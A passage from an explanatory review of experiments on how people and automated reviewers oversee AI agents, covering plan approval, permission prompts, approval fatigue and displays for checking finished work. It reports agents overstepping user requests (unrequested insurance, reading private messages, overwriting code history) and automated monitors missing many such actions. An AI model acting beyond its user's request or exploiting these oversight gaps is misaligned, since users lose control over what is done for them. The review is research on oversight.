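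*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plans in open-source software projects most often contain implementation steps, file locations and tests, and it recommends these three as the minimum. A developer who reads a plan containing only these learns what the agent will do, but not what it could have done instead.

### Evidence from newer studies

Nobody appears to have repeated *Plan-Then-Execute* with a current model. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in plans for their experiment on cognitive forcing, but the experiment did not settle whether prompting people to question a plan helps them reject a bad one.

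In the most similar other study, people knew that their job was to find errors. For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to repair plans and use them to answer questions such as how many chapters a Harry Potter book has on average. GPT-4o generated the plans, which appeared as diagrams of connected steps. With a basic version of the tool, people could edit single steps or ask for a whole new plan. A fuller version could also rewrite a selected part of the plan and automatically merge or split steps.

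People produced slightly better plans with the basic version than with the fuller one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The fuller version's extra tools did save effort. Ten of the 13 people went through the plan carefully before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix.

Even these people, who used language models daily and tended to distrust their answers, became less careful during sessions that lasted 70 to 171 minutes. They stopped checking intermediate results and accepted ones that looked plausible, and they came to trust the automatic editing features more. He, Kim and colleagues attribute the decline in checking to fatigue, but growing trust could also explain it, and the study can't separate the two.

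They also tested how well a language model repairs a plan once someone has found a mistake. They damaged correct plans in known ways and gave the model instructions for repairing them. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% of the time when it saw and rewrote just the damaged part. When the repair required adding a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. A user who spots an omission and points to the right place may therefore still get back a faulty plan, and would need to read it again.

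Better models should write fewer flawed plans and repair them more reliably. But people may not get better at finding the remaining flaws, because errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Even in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where half of the original plans were flawed, people trusted the flawed plans as readily as the correct ones.

### What a plan is good for

These experiments support showing people a plan so that they can add what they know and want, but they give little reason to think that someone who clicks "accept" has checked the plan for mistakes.

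In the Lisbon example, a traveller who reads "choose the best fare under £600" can add "refundable only", if it occurs to them. They are more likely to mention that the conference hasn't yet accepted their talk if the agent asks, "Might you need to cancel?" Since the agent hasn't looked up any fares yet, it could also ask how much extra they would pay to be able to cancel. Otherwise it has to come back with the refundable and non-refundable fares before it pays.

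## Experiments in which people approve single actions

A traveller who has approved the plan "choose the best fare under £600" can still refuse a bad fare if the agent asks before paying. Many agents ask for approval before actions that could do harm. In experiments, the share of bad actions that people refuse has ranged from about one in seven to three in four.

### One dangerous command in a working session

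Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace step approval as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

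The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the automated check stopped alone.

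Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Some may have assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. Developers guarding their own systems might do much better. Because each person saw only one swapped prompt, we also can't tell from the published result how often testers refused harmless commands. If they did so as rarely as Claude Code's ordinary users, who approve 97% of prompts, some of them did notice the danger.

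Anthropic was explaining a new default, so it had an interest in this result. The comparison also used clearly dangerous commands, which the automated check is designed to block. The experiment is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers when they click through prompts during other work, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many they miss outside a test.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic attributes such misses to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They may be tired, but they may also have learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a person interviewed about everyday AI use who said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A break might restore a tired user's attention, but it wouldn't change this person's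 expectation that the AI will do a good job.

Under either explanation, each extra prompt can make the others less effective. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions and the last is dangerous. Going by Anthropic's figures, a user who is asked about all 60 has about a 5% chance of refusing the last one. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions, including the last, the chance might be nearer 17%. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June 2026, argues on similar grounds that asking people too often can reduce safety.

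Prompts also often give people too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that uninformative prompts had contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a setup script without showing the script's contents. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 reports, some from users who had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

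*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends testing reviewers with proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. A company that did this regularly would learn how many errors its reviewers catch. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

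### Stating the consequence of an action

An attentive user may still approve a harmful action if the permission prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an agent reconciles supplier invoices for a user who wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". The agent copies rows from the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor.

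Nothing in the prompt looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email and the file name is unremarkable. To recognise the problem, the user has to connect the attachment with the earlier copying and the original instruction. *SafetyDrift* describes this kind of sequence, which is unsafe even though each step is safe in its immediate context.

Hossain and colleagues designed a display that makes this connection for the user. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states what the action would do, beginning with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The display doesn't indicate that sending the file would break the instruction, so the user still has to judge that.

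The researchers compared four displays, showing each to 20 of the 80 volunteers. Every volunteer reviewed 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first display, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also gave the original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the new display, contained the same facts as the log.

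| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, whether as the full log or as the statement of consequence. The difference between the two is uncertain. After adjustment for task and participant, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the statement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement also seemed to save a few seconds.

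Unlike the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, people could tell safe requests from unsafe ones to some extent. Their approval rate was 37 percentage points higher for safe requests than for unsafe ones with the plain prompt, and 62 points higher with the statement of consequence, so they were not simply refusing more of everything.

The better displays still have drawbacks. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the plain prompt and 55 minutes with the statement of consequence. People also refused 14% of the safe requests with the statement, compared with 8% with the plain prompt. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved in the same way, those shown the statement would refuse about 14 of the 99 safe requests and have a three in four chance of catching the unsafe one. These results favour saving such displays for actions that could do serious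 harm.

The statement didn't help with the most indirect cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the statement. A single sentence may leave out too much when a file has passed through several others.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Even with the plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share refused by Anthropic's testers. The volunteers arguably had the harder task, because the prompt often didn't show the danger, whereas Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous as written.

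But half of the requests the volunteers judged were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Refusing half at random would have caught about half of the unsafe ones. Judging requests was also their whole task, and they made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, in a session that was supposedly about coding.

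The conditions in a third experiment were closer to the volunteers'. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action.

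| Experiment | Bad requests | Other work to do | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | None | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | None | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequence | 6 of 12 | None | 75.8% |

The experiments also differ in their participants and in what counts as a bad request, so the table can't show how much each condition matters. But the pattern fits the older experiments on automation, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Someone who has handed over a task to do other work is in a position more like that of Anthropic's testers. The higher figures are closer to what people can do when they are deliberately looking for problems.

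### Asking less often

If too many prompts wear people out, a product could ask only about the actions that matter. Yan tested two ways of doing this with the same 18 actions. In one group, an AI model reviewed each action first and passed only ten to the user. These included all seven that went beyond the request, but people refused only 54% of the seven, no more than the group that decided on all 18. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short to cause fatigue that a filter could relieve.

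Yan's third group set standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, each person chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the request. The rules and refusals together stopped 40% of these actions. After adjustment, this was about 20 percentage points fewer than in the group asked to approve every action. Yet people in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

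It isn't clear why the people with rules approved so much. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. They also saw a different selection of prompts, because their rules had already blocked or allowed some actions.

Going beyond a request is not always harmful, either. Across the three groups, 84% to 100% of people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Stronger evidence of careless approval is that people approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but a user who never wants an action taken is safer setting a rule against it than relying on refusing it each time.

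In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four strategies to supervise agents operating live websites through a computer's screen. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that the moment called for a decision. The invoice example shows how easily such a moment can seem routine.

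Supervising an agent can also narrow people's attention too much. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as false claims that an item is nearly sold out. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, but several admitted looking only at the item the agent selected. A traveller who did the same might check the £548 fare carefully and miss the refundable one below it.

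### When another AI approves the action

The main alternative to asking the user is to have a second AI system decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews commercial agents and finds that they often offer no other alternative to frequent prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's system for Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its restricted workspace. In Claude Code, a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

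The user then defers to the agent about what to do and to the reviewer about whether it is safe. The user needs good reasons to defer to the reviewer just as much as to the agent, such as evidence of how well the reviewer performs on similar commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an automated check on the agent's actions. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. This makes it more independent than a reviewer that reads only the agent's summary. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. Some actions skip both stages, including edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.

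In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. These errors do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The automated check was better at assessing what a command would do than what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

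An independent test suggests that actions that go too far are much harder to catch when requests are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used requests that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action open. The April version of Anthropic's system missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues stress that their workload was different in kind from Anthropic's. Anthropic has since strengthened the automated check, so its current miss rate on such requests may be lower.

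Whether users should defer to the automated check therefore depends on the action and on what they would otherwise do. For users who click through prompts, the evidence favours the check by a wide margin on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledges that people who review every action carefully may be worse off with the check, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the automated check still lets some dangerous commands through.

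Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules for what the reviewer should block, including one against sending internal data to outsiders. Users can edit these rules, but those who don't are accepting the company's view of what is dangerous, which may differ from their own.

A reviewer also can't supply information the user has left out. In the Lisbon booking, the user hasn't told either AI that the conference may reject the talk, so the AIs' agreement isn't evidence that the non-refundable fare is suitable.

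Users can combine different kinds of approval. In Claude Code, an explicit "ask" rule for a tool triggers a prompt even when the automated check handles other actions. A travel agent could similarly leave searches and forms to the automated check and ask the traveller only before paying. One prompt per trip would cause little fatigue. Yan's results suggest that the prompt alone wouldn't be enough, since about a third of the people who decided on every action still agreed to the $12 insurance that nobody had requested. The prompt would also have to show that the £548 fare is non-refundable and that the right to cancel costs £42 more.

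## Experiments in which people review finished work

People who check an agent's work only after it finishes depend on what the agent shows them. *HANSEL* (2026), which proposes a new way to check finished work, says that web agents often provide links to the pages they visited, in addition to a summary or a full trace. In experiments with these and newer displays, people often accepted wrong answers, and a better display can make people more confident without helping them find more errors.

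### Missing errors in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check the work of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and reviewed them using the product's existing trace, which describes every action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots.

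One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which said the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another user said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent had left the official website.

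These are joint failures of a person and an agent, so we can't infer from them how many errors a careful reader of the trace would find. Participants were also dividing their attention between tasks. But eight of the 12 wanted to use agents this way, leaving them to run and reviewing the results later. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to understand.

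### Three shorter displays

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short text with underlined claims that opened the relevant screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

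| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

(Participants could also reply that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for some tasks.)

The specification did best but took about a third longer than the other two displays. People using it also opened the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text, so the extra reading may explain part of its advantage. The figures for wrong answers represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the errors may have been easier to spot in the specification's tasks.

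### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

This reasoning is unreliable because agents often make mistakes while following sensible steps. "Found the conference dates, searched for flights, chose a fare within budget" fits a booking for the wrong week as well as it fits a correct one. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its steps look sensible in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones. An answer with sensible-looking steps then still has a 29% chance of being wrong. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the steps but may leave out the detail that the agent misread.

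People still need some information about how the agent did the task. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, even though the task required it. Others felt lost when the specification separated facts from the steps that produced them.

Evidence can also falsely reassure people. One person accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Similarly, a traveller who hasn't thought about cancelling could see proof that the dates, airport and price are right and conclude that the booking is fine.

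### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

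The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old displays, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. J is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the 41-second difference by a standard deviation of about 62 and applying the correction gives −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new display.

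| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy improved by only two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

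With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident on average than people who found one (4.8 compared with 4.2). Feeling sure after a review like this is therefore little reason to think the answer is right.

The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the display from the agent's own account rather than an independent check, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. People also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

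In the rule for when to check, the new display reduces the effort of a check, c, but leaves the chance of catching an error, d, unchanged. That would be a modest improvement if users were no more confident than before, but users who wrongly feel sure may skip a further check they need. The study didn't test whether this happens. It may also have understated the difference between the displays in everyday use, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which few users would do for a low-stakes task.

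### Long reasoning traces and self-assessment

A much larger experiment also found that showing people more of an AI's reasoning didn't help them judge its work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten questions in the style of the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered only five correctly. One group saw just the AI's answer, another also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

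| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 5. People who saw only the answer beat that by about 1.2 questions, while people who saw the full trace beat it by less than half a question. All three groups overestimated their scores. The full-trace group did so most, because its members gave about the same estimates as the others but got fewer questions right. In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores, even though Fernandes and colleagues had promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

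The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. The summary increased trust without improving scores. The full trace came from a smaller model, since GPT-5's complete reasoning isn't available, and only this group had to press a button to see the answer. The length of the trace may therefore not be the only reason for the group's lower scores. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer to encourage people to think for themselves first, an approach similar to cognitive forcing. About a fifth of the group described doing so, but 35% mostly took their answers from the AI.

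In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the long traces of R1, a reasoning model, as the least comprehensible and most mentally demanding of the kinds tested. The same traces were the most useful for training other models, so a trace that helps a model reason well may still be hard for a person to check.

### Showing the paths the agent didn't take

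The answers in these experiments were mostly either right or wrong. An answer can also be correct for the request but not fit the user's situation. Suppose a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent gives the price for state residents, and the teacher confirms it on the website. But some of the children live in another state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door.

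In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display of the other choices an agent could have made. With the display, users don't have to think of an alternative and ask about it, as they do with contrastive explanations in formal planning.

The researchers recruited 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each considered two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Expert analysts had found many defensible ways to analyse the data, and the results ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated their belief, looked at what they were told was an AI agent's work, and then stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen for its extreme result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices that led to each result.

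Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured overreliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given the result a weight of 0.6. Showing people several analyses reduced the weight by about 0.28, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.41. People also ended up closer to the middle of the range of results, though that difference was less certain.

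Reviewing the alternatives took participants an extra 138 seconds. They rated the material about 0.7 points more complex on a nine-point scale, and its presentation about 0.4 points more demanding. Two thirds still preferred seeing several analyses. Participants rarely came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

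This is good evidence that people follow a single defensible result too closely when they can't see the others. The size of the benefit is harder to apply elsewhere because the single analysis used for comparison had an extreme result, and following a typical one would have done less harm. The measure also counts moving towards the extreme as a mistake, although the questions had no agreed right answer. The researchers departed from their original plan by removing very high and very low weights, and some participants found the task confusing.

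An agent would also have to find reasonable alternatives itself, whereas experts supplied them in this experiment. That would be easy in the Lisbon booking, where the agent could look up the refundable fare without buying it. It is harder when the agent can learn an option's outcome only by taking an action that can't be undone. Even when the agent can find alternatives, the user may choose badly among them. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs.

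### Pointing out decisions during the run

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) concludes from earlier research that reviewing finished output is not enough for calibrated trust, and argues for checks while the agent works. But watching an agent is tedious. In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 10 of 12 people who used agents daily said they often watched for mistakes. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow, and one who couldn't judge what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it." Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

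Sidecar, the tool built in response, opens a second chat window beside the main one and lists the agent's implicit decisions there, along with ideas the user might want to explore. For instance, if an agent building a website for shared meals chose a formula for the number of dishes, Sidecar would point out the choice and show the relevant code. The user can discuss the decision in the second window without changing the agent's work.

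Sixteen people tried the agents with and without Sidecar, half of them making videos and half building small web tools. Sidecar reduced the share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs from 35% to 13%. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for having considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of rose from 4 to 6. The median for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5, and some people struggled with suggestions that were too frequent or too far ahead of the work.

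The evidence that Sidecar made people more aware of implicit decisions is weaker. The median rating for noticing choices they hadn't asked for rose from 5 to 6, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.242). Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one pointed out that this could let a user stop a run early. But the study relied on participants' own reports and did not count how many unwanted decisions they missed.

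The decisions shown to the user also have to be ones the user cares about. A designer without a coding background saw details of an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts. An AI travel agent could waste its user's attention by reporting which search site it used but not the fare conditions.

### Finding out who decided what

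Another tool, CoTrace, analyzes a finished conversation to identify who introduced each requirement. If a user asked for a day's itinerary in Manhattan and the AI added a rest stop after lunch, CoTrace would attribute the rest stop to the AI. It also looks for indirect influence, such as when an AI's question leads the user to set a new condition.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used CoTrace to analyse 638 real conversations with chatbots. Users contributed 75% to 89% of the goal-setting, depending on the type of task, but the AI contributed more to specific requirements. In separate simulations, vague instructions from the simulated user left more of these smaller decisions to the AI, whose share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%.

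Kim and colleagues asked ten people to plan a trip with an AI, rate each side's contribution from 1 to 5, and then rate it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Nine said the analysis helped them notice something they had missed. One was surprised by how much the AI had decided "without me explicitly stating" it.

The largest change was in people's ratings of their own part in carrying out the task, which fell by an average of 1.8 points. Ratings of their own part in shaping its goals rose by 0.2, and ratings of the AI's part in shaping them fell by 0.4. Individual ratings moved in both directions, so some people may have become more aware of the AI's decisions while others concluded that they had been more in charge than they thought. The study had no comparison group, and seeing CoTrace's scores may have influenced the second set of ratings. The researchers asked about contribution and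 satisfaction, but not about how much effort the review took.

CoTrace may also miss decisions that an agent never mentions. In the simulations, assistants introduced 43% of requirements when they had to send a message before using a tool, but only 25% when they didn't have to. Some of this difference may be real, since writing a message gives an assistant a chance to propose requirements. But an agent that silently chose a non-refundable fare would also leave little in the conversation for CoTrace to find.

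### What each kind of display can reveal

These displays help with different mistakes, as the Lisbon booking illustrates.

| What the display shows | What the traveller might see | A mistake it could reveal | A mistake it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "Found dates, searched flights, paid" | The agent never looked in the calendar | The agent misread the conference dates |
| Requirements | "Under £600: met" | The fare is over budget | Nobody listed the right to cancel as a requirement |
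| Evidence | The airline's page, with "non-refundable" highlighted | The agent described the fare wrongly | The agent overlooked a page about the conference |
| Alternatives | "Refundable seat: £590" | The traveller would have paid £42 more to be able to cancel | The agent never considered a later flight |

Showing alternatives is the most direct way to reveal an implicit decision. A list of assumptions can also reveal the decision if it includes the relevant one, such as "You won't need to cancel." In the trace studies, people liked seeing the agent's assumptions and expected them to be more useful in daily life than in the experiments, where most answers were either right or wrong.

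The trace studies are too small to rank the displays, but they show that experienced users miss many errors. Even with the best design, they overlooked 11 of 24 wrong answers. The true share of errors they catch could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%, and could well be lower for people without a technical background. The time saved in finding errors may be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The interval for false confidence barely excludes zero, and it comes from comparing 11 missed errors with 11 others.

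The evidence on showing alternative analyses is stronger. In a test with 48 people, overreliance clearly fell and reviewing clearly took longer, but it was unclear whether showing nine analyses had a different effect from showing three. Sidecar's test was large enough to show that people stayed with the task and found it more demanding, but not that they noticed more of the agent's decisions.

A study that ranks displays by the errors people catch would need about 80 judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 75%. The last trace study had 24 per display. The study would also need to use the same tasks for every display and include several kinds of mistake, because a checklist's results would depend on how many of the agent's mistakes broke a listed requirement and how many were choices that nobody had thought to list.

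## What usage records and interviews show

Because experimenters plant the errors themselves, they can count the bad plans that people miss. Records from everyday use show how people behave when their own projects are at stake, but rarely show whether someone was right to approve or reject an action.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions.

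However, users could produce both figures while reviewing prompts and plans with equal care. Suppose a user rejects 80% of the proposals they would object to on reflection, and 1% of the others. That user would reject about 3% of prompts if 2.5% of them were objectionable, and 39% of plans if 48% were. Plans are probably objectionable more often than prompts because each plan contains many steps. If each step independently had a 2.5% chance of being objectionable, 22% of ten-step plans would contain at least one objectionable step.

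Users may also reject a plan to ask for changes. A developer who likes most of a plan but wants one more test can send it back with little work wasted, because the agent hasn't started. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks than people who don't, or be more careful to begin with.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were flawed, or how many of the approved ones were. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants who couldn't edit plans distrusted correct ones as often as flawed ones, so a rejection rate can't show that people recognise flaws. The 39% does show that many users want something different from what the agent proposes and say so when given the chance.

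The 97% approval rate is just as ambiguous, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it assesses. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides better evidence of careless approval, since most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

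### Permission given in advance

The 97% covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because such a program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

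A user who writes such a rule defers to the agent on every later command the rule covers, without seeing those commands. If the traveller to Lisbon got tired of approving each search and told the agent to use the browser freely, they would also be allowing it to pay.

Trębacz and colleagues report similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python". They also report that some users remove all restrictions because they are frustrated with prompts. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three times under automated review. They don't report how often people approve such requests, so there is no figure to compare with Anthropic's 97%.

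The August figures cover only Claude Code, whose users mostly write software and can often test an agent's work before releasing it. A traveller can't test a booking that way, so the figures are a poor guide to how people supervise agents that send emails or shop. Approval rates will also become less informative as fewer people see prompts, because in late October 2026 Anthropic began making automated approval the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

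### Growing trust or a new way of supervising

People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

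Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs changing. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, which suggests the user was following the work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

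The rise in interruptions per turn may not mean that people watch more closely, because experienced users may also let each turn run longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12, where expertise means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if turns also lengthened from five actions to 12 as users gained experience, interruptions would fall from one in every 100 actions to one in every 133, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled.

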